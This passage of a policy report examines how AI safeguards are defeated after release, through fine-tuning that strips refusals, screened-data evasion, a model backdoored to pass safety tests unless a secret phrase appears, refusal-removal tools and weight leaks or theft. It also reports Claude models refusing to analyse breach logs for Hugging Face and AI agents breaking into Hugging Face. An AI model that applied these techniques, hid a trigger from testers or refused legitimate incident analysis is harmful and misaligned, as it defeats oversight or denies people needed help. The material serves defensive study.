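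A copier may not need the model's hidden reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* argues that researchers have tested defences against the wrong kind of copier, one who distils a model and then stops training. If the copier continues with reinforcement learning, summaries of the reasoning and the final answers are enough to copy reasoning ability. Developers show customers both, and could hardly withhold the answers.

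The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. SecureWorld explains that these answers could have shallower reasoning or a different style, and that the developer would not tell the account holder. Secrecy matters because a copier who notices the change can switch to another route, and the advisory says Chinese companies already check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures. Secrecy also means that a software company wrongly suspected of distillation could receive worse code for months without knowing why. *DistillGuard* tested defences that change a model's output and concluded that developers who want robust protection need other methods. It suggests watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the answers. These might help to prove that somebody had copied a model, but only after the copy had been made.

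After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the three categories fraudsters had exploited most. It has published no figures on the effect. Verification raises the price of an account, but a company training a major model can pay much more than the hobbyists who use relays.

The agencies also recommend that developers, clouds and aggregators compare the activity on their services. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. But Just Security, citing an April report by Bloomberg, says sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to exchange. Clearer rules could remove that obstacle fairly easily. Shared indicators would still help only with future requests, so a company that has already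 finished training its model on copied answers can publish the weights.

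## Changing the model by fine-tuning

A customer can fine-tune an existing model with a little further training, whereas distillation trains a new one. Customers often do this for ordinary reasons, such as teaching the model their house style for reports. Fine-tuning undermines a scoped safety claim because the developer did not test the weights the customer is using, even if the customer obeys every rule about use.

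### Hosted services and downloaded weights

When a provider sells fine-tuning as a hosted service, the customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains a private copy of its model on them, and the customer uses the copy through an API. Because the weights never leave the provider's computers, the provider can screen the examples, add some of its own, test the finished copy and withdraw it later. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do the same training on their own or rented hardware without the developer knowing. As Clifford observes, nobody can reliably oversee how people modify such a model after its release.

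*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on as few as ten examples can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers collected 330 harmful requests of 11 kinds that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers. Initially, 1.8% of the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI then offered for hosted fine-tuning, received the worst grade. Training it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share to 88.8%. The examples didn't overlap with the test requests, so the model had become more compliant in general. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with 100.

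Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the rate of harmful responses. One pass through Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The starting rate was higher than before because the model had different standing instructions.) Dolly, another harmless set, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Requests about malicious software, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more easily than the rest, so a quick check on some other subject might have missed the change.

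*DataShield* (2026) later compared the internals of models before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but were more inclined to comply. This fits one of the explanations Qi and colleagues suggested, that training a model to be more helpful can work against its training to refuse. Most business data consists of requests followed by useful answers, so a model trained on thousands of these examples gets no practice at refusing.

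### What a hosting provider can check

Screening the training data works only against crude attacks. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's checks stopped none of their attacks. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged the answers in 21 of 100 harmful training examples, while GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples, so a stronger screen could catch many more. But no screen they tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of the ten examples they wrote to contain nothing explicitly harmful, and training on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Screening would not help with Alpaca either, because it contained nothing to flag.

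A provider can also mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. When the researchers added 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples, the rate after training was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without them. With Alpaca, it was about 20%, compared with 31.8%. Both rates were still far higher than the original model's.

Testing the finished copy is the best way to find accidental damage, because it measures the model the customer will use. It is less reliable against a customer who expects the test. The researchers made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst grade of answer to only 4.2% of the test requests, but to 63.3% when they added a secret phrase. A provider that tested it in the usual way would have approved it. The provider would still have some protection from monitoring traffic and from classifiers outside the model, which keep working whatever the customer has done to the weights.

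The weakness in data screening has persisted in the three years since these experiments. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which specially designed data passed the screening on hosted services and still made models behave harmfully.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service could no longer start using it from 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't begin new training after 6 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, so the closure should not be counted as a safety measure. Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the model they are based on, and OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for 23 October 2026. Meta can't retire altered copies of Llama 2 this way.

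After OpenAI's announcement, Google still sold managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Amazon Bedrock still sold it for Claude, according to the software company Tessl. When a cloud company tunes another developer's model, the developer's safety claim depends partly on whether the cloud company tests the tuned model.

### A harmless specialisation

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it refuses 90% of harmful test requests, and concludes that it is safe enough to answer patients' questions. A company that makes software for clinics then fine-tunes the model on several thousand medical consultations, none of them harmful. The company tests the fine-tuned model's medical knowledge, finds that it scores as well as before, and sells the product.

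Suppose the tuning has also raised the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse from 10% to 40%. The developer's test was sound and the software company broke no rule, but a patient who asks for help forging a prescription is now much more likely to get it. The company's own test couldn't have revealed this because it measured only medical knowledge. These figures are invented, but in *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 33% to 38% of the harmful requests in three safety tests after training on harmless medical questions.

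*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to find and fix the damage, because the damage is in the tuned copy and not in the model the developer released. When the weights have been downloaded, that work falls to the software company, which may not know it is needed.

Several studies have compared medical models with the general models they were tuned from. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, medical tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85 and that of the smaller Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure, including handling contradictory information. Such failures could harm patients even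 when they ask nothing improper.

The results are mixed, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, had become safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe. A developer therefore can't subtract a standard amount from the original model's safety score and has to have each tuned model tested, perhaps more than once. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) concludes that a robust estimate requires several rounds of tuning and testing. That much work would be hard for a small company that updates its model every month.

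### Tamper resistance and how to measure it

A developer that can't supervise the tuning can try to build safeguards that survive it. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard when someone can alter the model freely. Researchers usually measure this effort in training steps (each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples), tokens of training text, or money.

The result of a fine-tuning test depends heavily on how hard the testers try to find effective settings. The same training data can ruin a model, barely affect it or remove its refusals, depending on settings such as how far each step moves the weights. A fair test therefore has to search for the settings that suit the attacker. It also has to check that the altered model is still useful, because a model that complies with every request may lack the knowledge to help. When Hossain and colleagues looked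 only for the most harmful-seeming version of Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

The main comparison tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of different settings for each combination. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and excluded any altered model that had lost more than 10% of its general-knowledge score. Each model scored above 0.74 in its worst case. None had more than about 8 billion weights, but larger models don't seem to resist tampering better. In a separate, smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

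Five of the 21 models had special defences against tampering. One was TAR, which simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR as the first method to hold up under the paper's tests. In *TamperBench*, TAR lowered the worst-case score by only 0.12. The defended model was also much less capable before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on general knowledge against 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

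Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when outsiders test them. The inventors needn't have been dishonest, since they chose the attacks, and a defence can work well against those and fail against others. Hossain's team adjusted a defence called Booster to resist a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and it cut Qwen3-8B's score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength training, no version of Booster kept the score of any model they tried below 0.82. Such a defence might still help with accidental damage, but someone who can run 64 steps can easily run more.

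### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these defences start with a model that has already been trained on the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep models from learning it. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

The filter first searched every training document for keywords that the researchers had taken from 24,453 documents on relevant subjects. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these keywords to need a closer look. A classifier then examined the rest and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous subjects. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search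 had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total.

The researchers tested the filtered models with a multiple-choice quiz on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. They had to revise the quiz first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. On the version where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their other abilities.

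The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after their initial training. Harmless tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but the same tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

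Missing knowledge is harder to restore than compliance because there is much more to teach. A model trained to refuse still has the facts, so fine-tuning only has to stop the refusals. The experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that ten examples can do that for hundreds of unrelated requests. If the model was never trained on the facts, fine-tuning has to supply them, and teaching it how one virus spreads doesn't teach it much about how to grow another. Ordinary fine-tuning is also unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident, since a clinic's consultations or a bank's letters don't contain it.

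### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract. The filter had removed particular facts but left the ability to understand scientific text, which makes the model useful to honest biologists.

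Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, so the researchers combined it with filtering. The combination worked until they also fine-tuned the models. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage in the prompt.

They reply that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is fair for a single question with a single answer, but less convincing for a long project, where a model with a search tool could find and combine hundreds of passages that a novice wouldn't understand. A hosting provider can at least make use of this weakness, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, by giving only trusted users a database of the missing knowledge, which would create an access tier without a second model.

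### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take ten thousand steps as the amount needed to recover the lost performance and estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, but O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle. The quiz they used and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

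Filtering offers much less protection where the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein properties. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance for at most about $80, though the cost rose with the size of the model. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering, but it offers little protection against someone who has the removed sequences.

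Newer methods of filtering training data make it even harder to give a model dangerous knowledge, at least in small experiments that use medicine as a harmless stand-in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one 30th. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because dangerous models will be large.

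*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered documents and also interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. It then measured how much medical text was needed to bring a model with about a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one. Undoing filtering alone took 100,000 tokens, and undoing the combined method took 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The smaller amount is about one novel's worth of text and the larger about 20, and neither would delay a determined attacker for long. These figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical text is a different test from answering questions about weapons.

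Another approach is to train the model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in one part of it, and then to delete that part. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated this way took 350 steps to relearn biology, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer also gets two models from one training run and can offer the complete one to vetted users.

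It is hard to say how much filtering training data protects current open-weight models. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained were small and had no training as chatbots, and a better attack might have succeeded sooner. They also tested only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so the results for real weapons work could be better or worse.

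Filtering also suits only some restrictions. It can support a claim that a model lacks the knowledge needed for a particular kind of harm, if that knowledge is specialised and hard to find elsewhere. It has worked poorly against toxic language and general willingness to help with harmful requests, and O'Brien and colleagues think this is because neither depends on precise facts. Phishing doesn't depend on precise facts either, so a developer that wants to stop people from using an open-weight model for it has to rely mainly on trained refusals, which fine-tuning on a few examples can remove.

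## Open release, leaked weights and stolen weights

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can withdraw a damaged copy of its model, but it can do nothing about a copy on someone else's computer. Copies get there when the developer publishes the weights, someone it trusted leaks them, or a thief steals them. The developer chooses only the first of these, but it loses control of the model in much the same way in all three cases.

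### What a copy of the weights allows

When a fraudster writes phishing emails with a downloaded model, the developer never receives the prompts and has no account to close. The fraudster can also remove the model's refusals, keep the altered model indefinitely and pass it on.

The developer can't repair the copies either. After the June jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic could apply a new classifier to every user. Moonshot AI could build an equally good classifier for its open-weight Kimi models, but only people who wanted it would install it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that developers lose such options permanently when they release weights, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

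Users may not need to alter current open-weight models to get help with hacking. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the safeguards on Z.AI's GLM-5.2 allow it to help develop exploits.

Some limits survive release. If the developer kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data, every copy lacks it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes such filtering as a more robust protection for open-weight models, but says the available techniques are immature overall. Websites that distribute models can refuse to host a particular one. Licences and laws still apply, but enforcing them requires finding the user.

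The largest open models need expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even at half a byte per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Most people who want to use such a model therefore have to rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor them but may choose not to. Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, stores no prompts from its main service by default (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*).

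Renting is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far. The need for special hardware doesn't last long. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lag the best models by a year or less.

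### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced the language model LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also send pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and to GitHub, which removed a program for downloading the weights, but the torrent kept working. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. The takedown requests probably made the weights harder for casual users to find, and may have discouraged companies from building products on them, but they didn't recover any copies. In July,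 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it wrote like the models of the French company Mistral AI. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. The copy had a watermark, which might help identify the leaker but didn't stop anyone from using the model. Mensch commented on the page to suggest that the uploader credit Mistral, but he didn't demand the model's removal.

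Mistral's weights leaked through a customer it had trusted with them, and LLaMA's probably leaked through an approved researcher. Vetting can also fail when users get only a login, but the damage is easier to limit. Anthropic could cut off the forum group that used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, whereas anyone who downloaded LLaMA in 2023 can still run it.

### How well developers guard their weights

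*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
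| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The RAND report identifies 38 ways to attack the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A well-guarded data centre gives little protection if a copy of the weights is also on an employee's laptop. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that employees' laptops still sometimes held such copies.

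Developers say little in public about which level they have reached. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The limit is useful because weights are large files. At 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte takes more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice the theft. Anthropic did not claim it could stop sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically, so these measures probably correspond to roughly SL2 or SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, but that doesn't show that the company has reached them.

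SL5 still seems some way off. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes a national effort to achieve it. Until developers reach SL5, they can't safely assume that their weights are secure against a determined intelligence agency.

Serving a model through other companies' clouds gives thieves more places to attack. Claude runs on AWS's computers as well as Anthropic's, so a thief can target the weaker of the two. An attack on one company can also spread to another. In October 2026, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then used it to get into those machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). According to 杨, the criminals gained access to unfinished model weights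 belonging to a few customers, though their aim was to steal access tokens for resale.

No developer seems to have confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is good evidence that nobody has stolen such a model and posted it online, since people would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence that no intelligence agency has stolen one, because an agency would have every reason to use it quietly.

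A rival can also steal the methods used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and that an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation. The rival would still have to pay for training, but the original developer would have no control over the resulting model.

### Altered models and the platforms that carry them

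People who remove the refusals from open-weight models often share the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 copies that people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Removing refusals used to require some knowledge of a model's internal workings, but in late 2025 a free tool called Heretic made it possible with a single command. The number of new uncensored models then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

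An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The total is about 179 million downloads, but a few models account for a large share of them. The tenth most popular had more than 2.5 million. Far fewer people than downloads were involved, because one person or automated program can download a model many times.

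These figures are better evidence of how easy it is to alter a model than of how much harm results. 10a Labs used an AI classifier to sort its search results, and nobody checked the classifier's accuracy by hand. About 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, which makes them convenient to run on a laptop but far weaker than the best open models. Some models also still refuse unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of such requests.

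Hugging Face leaves most of these models up. It had flagged only 1,916 (16.5%) of the models that Lin and colleagues found as violating its content policy, and the flag was a warning label that doesn't prevent downloads. An account called Triangle104, which had posted 936 repackaged uncensored models, did disappear from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the platform or the user removed them. It argues that the removal achieved little because copies survive under other accounts and on other sites, such as the model library Ollama. This is plausible, but 10a Labs doesn't report how many of the 936 are still available elsewhere.

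Because three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, 10a Labs suggests that action against a few repackagers would affect more users than action against the people who make the originals. Such action would probably cause some disruption, but software does much of the repackaging, so other people could take over. It would also affect people who don't use uncensored models, because one of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary.

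GitHub faces a similar choice about applications. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects there that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, including malware generators. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Some established businesses also sell access to uncensored models. Venice.ai, for example, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and charges for access to its uncensored models by the token. A government could find and regulate a company like that much more easily than it could find everyone who has downloaded the model.

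### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting access to a closed model protects less once people can download an equally capable open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open model lags by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Several leading open models since 2024 have been about two to six months behind at launch.

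Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate for GLM-5.3. That estimate and AISI's are based on different tests, so it is hard to say whether the gap is still narrowing.

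Test scores may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

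The lag limits what even a perfectly enforced restriction can achieve. The US government's order of 12 June 2026 was meant to keep Fable 5 from foreigners. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the index Raschka used. Even if Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it would have kept that level of general ability from foreigners for less than five months. The delay might have been somewhat longer for hacking ability.

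If unrestricted models lag six months behind a developer's newest model, the developer can always withhold roughly the last six months of progress by restricting each new model in turn. A hospital that needs a year to replace an old system would still be exposed for the second half of that year.

Defenders can also give attackers information when they publish security fixes. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users, and the code changes helped reveal the flaws in the old version. If someone does this with a private copy of the model, Z.AI can't detect it.

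The lag could grow if fewer companies publish strong models. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties, possibly before the end of 2026, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later.

### The case for open release

Users of a closed model depend on its provider, even in an emergency. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Claude Fable 5 and Opus refused to analyse the attack logs. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A month earlier, Fable 5 had become unavailable to everyone within hours of a government order. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers faces neither problem, because nobody else can withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards.

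Open models also offer more privacy than closed ones can easily match. A hospital that runs the model itself doesn't have to send patients' records to a developer or a cloud company, or trust either one's promises about data retention. A German manufacturer can keep its text away from American companies, so it doesn't have to worry about the CLOUD Act.

Researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights to test how well 21 models resisted tampering, and AISI says some of its safety research also requires them. When only the developer has the weights, it can choose who examines them and on what terms.

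Publishing weights also creates competition. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, demand exceeded its computing capacity within three days and the company stopped accepting new subscribers, according to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model and compete on price. This competition also answers the objection that structured access gives a few companies too much power.

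Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His reply is convincing for hospitals but less so for Hugging Face, which had people able to investigate the attack and needed a model that would help them.

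Vetted access could provide some of the same benefits. A security team that has already joined Anthropic's verification programme should get fewer refusals during an attack, though it still needs Anthropic's approval and a working connection. Developers could let outside researchers study the weights under supervision, but the developers would then choose who examines their models. The privacy of running a model oneself is harder to replace, but many people lack the skill or hardware to do that, and Koebler expects a move to local models would exclude some of those who could benefit most.

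These arguments are strongest for models whose abilities are already widely available, because one more open model then adds little danger, and weakest for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability. A developer could keep such a model closed while defenders prepare, and publish the weights later if the risk turned out to be small. Once it had published them, it couldn't take them back, even if the risk turned out to be large. Waiting would leave users without the privacy and independence of an open model for some months, and would protect others only until another developer published a similar model. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models doesn't cover open ones, The Next Web reports.

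## What contracts, licences and laws can enforce

A developer that can't close an account or recall a copy can still go to court. To benefit from suing, it has to identify the user, prove that the user broke a rule the court will enforce, and get a remedy that works where the user lives. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over a breach of its rules on responsible use (*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024). They doubted that such a suit would succeed in the United States, mainly because developers may not own what they are trying to control.

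### Copyright in weights and answers

Most software licences rest on copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, and the licence grants permission on certain conditions. If a user breaks a condition that is closely tied to copying, the owner can sue for infringement, and a court can order the user to stop and pay damages. Copyright binds even people who never agreed to a licence, so it would be very useful to a developer whose model weights have spread to strangers.

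Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. American copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

The best counterargument is that copying object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is infringement even though nobody writes it by hand either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human original. The distinction is reasonable, but they are predicting what courts will decide.

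Developers could instead claim copyright in the small program that runs the weights, but users can easily run them with a different program. Developers could also argue that the weights contain copies of material they own, but that would be a dangerous argument for companies defending themselves against authors who say the models contain copies of their books.

The case for copyright in a model's answers is weaker still. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material a machine produced without human creative control, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. Developers' terms also generally give the user whatever rights exist in the answers. A company that trains a model on Claude's answers is therefore probably not infringing any copyright held by Anthropic.

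### Who is bound by a contract

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. American courts usually accept a click on an "I agree" button, or even use of a site with a conspicuous link to the terms, as agreement, so anyone who opens a Claude account has probably agreed. But someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy of an open-weight model may never have seen the terms. If a customer posts 10,000 of Claude's answers online, a stranger who trains a model on them has made no agreement with Anthropic.

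A developer that proves a breach can claim money for its losses, but these may be hard to show. If a customer uses ChatGPT to write propaganda, for example, most of the harm falls on other people rather than the developer.

The contract may also conflict with federal copyright law. American contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A term that forbids copying that copyright law allows may therefore be unenforceable.

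Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reasoned that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the two parties. In 2022 the Second Circuit in New York rejected a claim by the song lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying that its terms forbade. The court considered the claim an attempt to control copying, which is the job of copyright law. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, rejected claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts, because X's terms would have created a private copyright system in conflict with the federal one. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (Rub, 2024) welcomed this reasoning but described it as very rare, and as a way around many Ninth Circuit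 cases that had favoured contracts.

Henderson and Lemley expect a ban on training competing models to be the hardest term to enforce, because it restricts the reuse of text nobody owns and courts dislike contracts that suppress competition. Courts are more likely to enforce bans on impersonation or malicious software, because these concern harm to other people. This is fairly good news for safety, since these terms are the most relevant to dangerous uses. But Henderson and Lemley also expect developers to enforce their terms against competitors first, because more money is at stake.

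In the most relevant recent case, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for allegedly breaching its user agreement by collecting posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back on 30 March 2026, according to Crowell's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). She described the claims as involving "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026). An acceptable use policy is largely a restriction on purpose, so her reasoning should help developers that want to enforce one.

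It doesn't settle the question. Anthropic raised preemption again in the state court in August. Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy but didn't indicate how he would rule. A developer suing over its own model's answers usually couldn't make that privacy argument.

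If Anthropic wins, it will have helped establish a defence that others could use against its own ban on training other models on Claude's answers. Henderson and Lemley had predicted that developers who collect data from the web would be reluctant to test their terms for this reason. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, criticises the US government for a similar inconsistency, because it defends American companies' training on the world's writing but condemns Chinese companies' training on American models' answers. The criticism is fair when applied to the training, but weaker when applied to the use of thousands of false accounts, which would be deceptive whatever the answers were for.

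### The Llama and Kimi licences

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a model intended for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Some of the researchers worked at institutes of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. Meta's acceptable use policy prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it doesn't seem to have sued.

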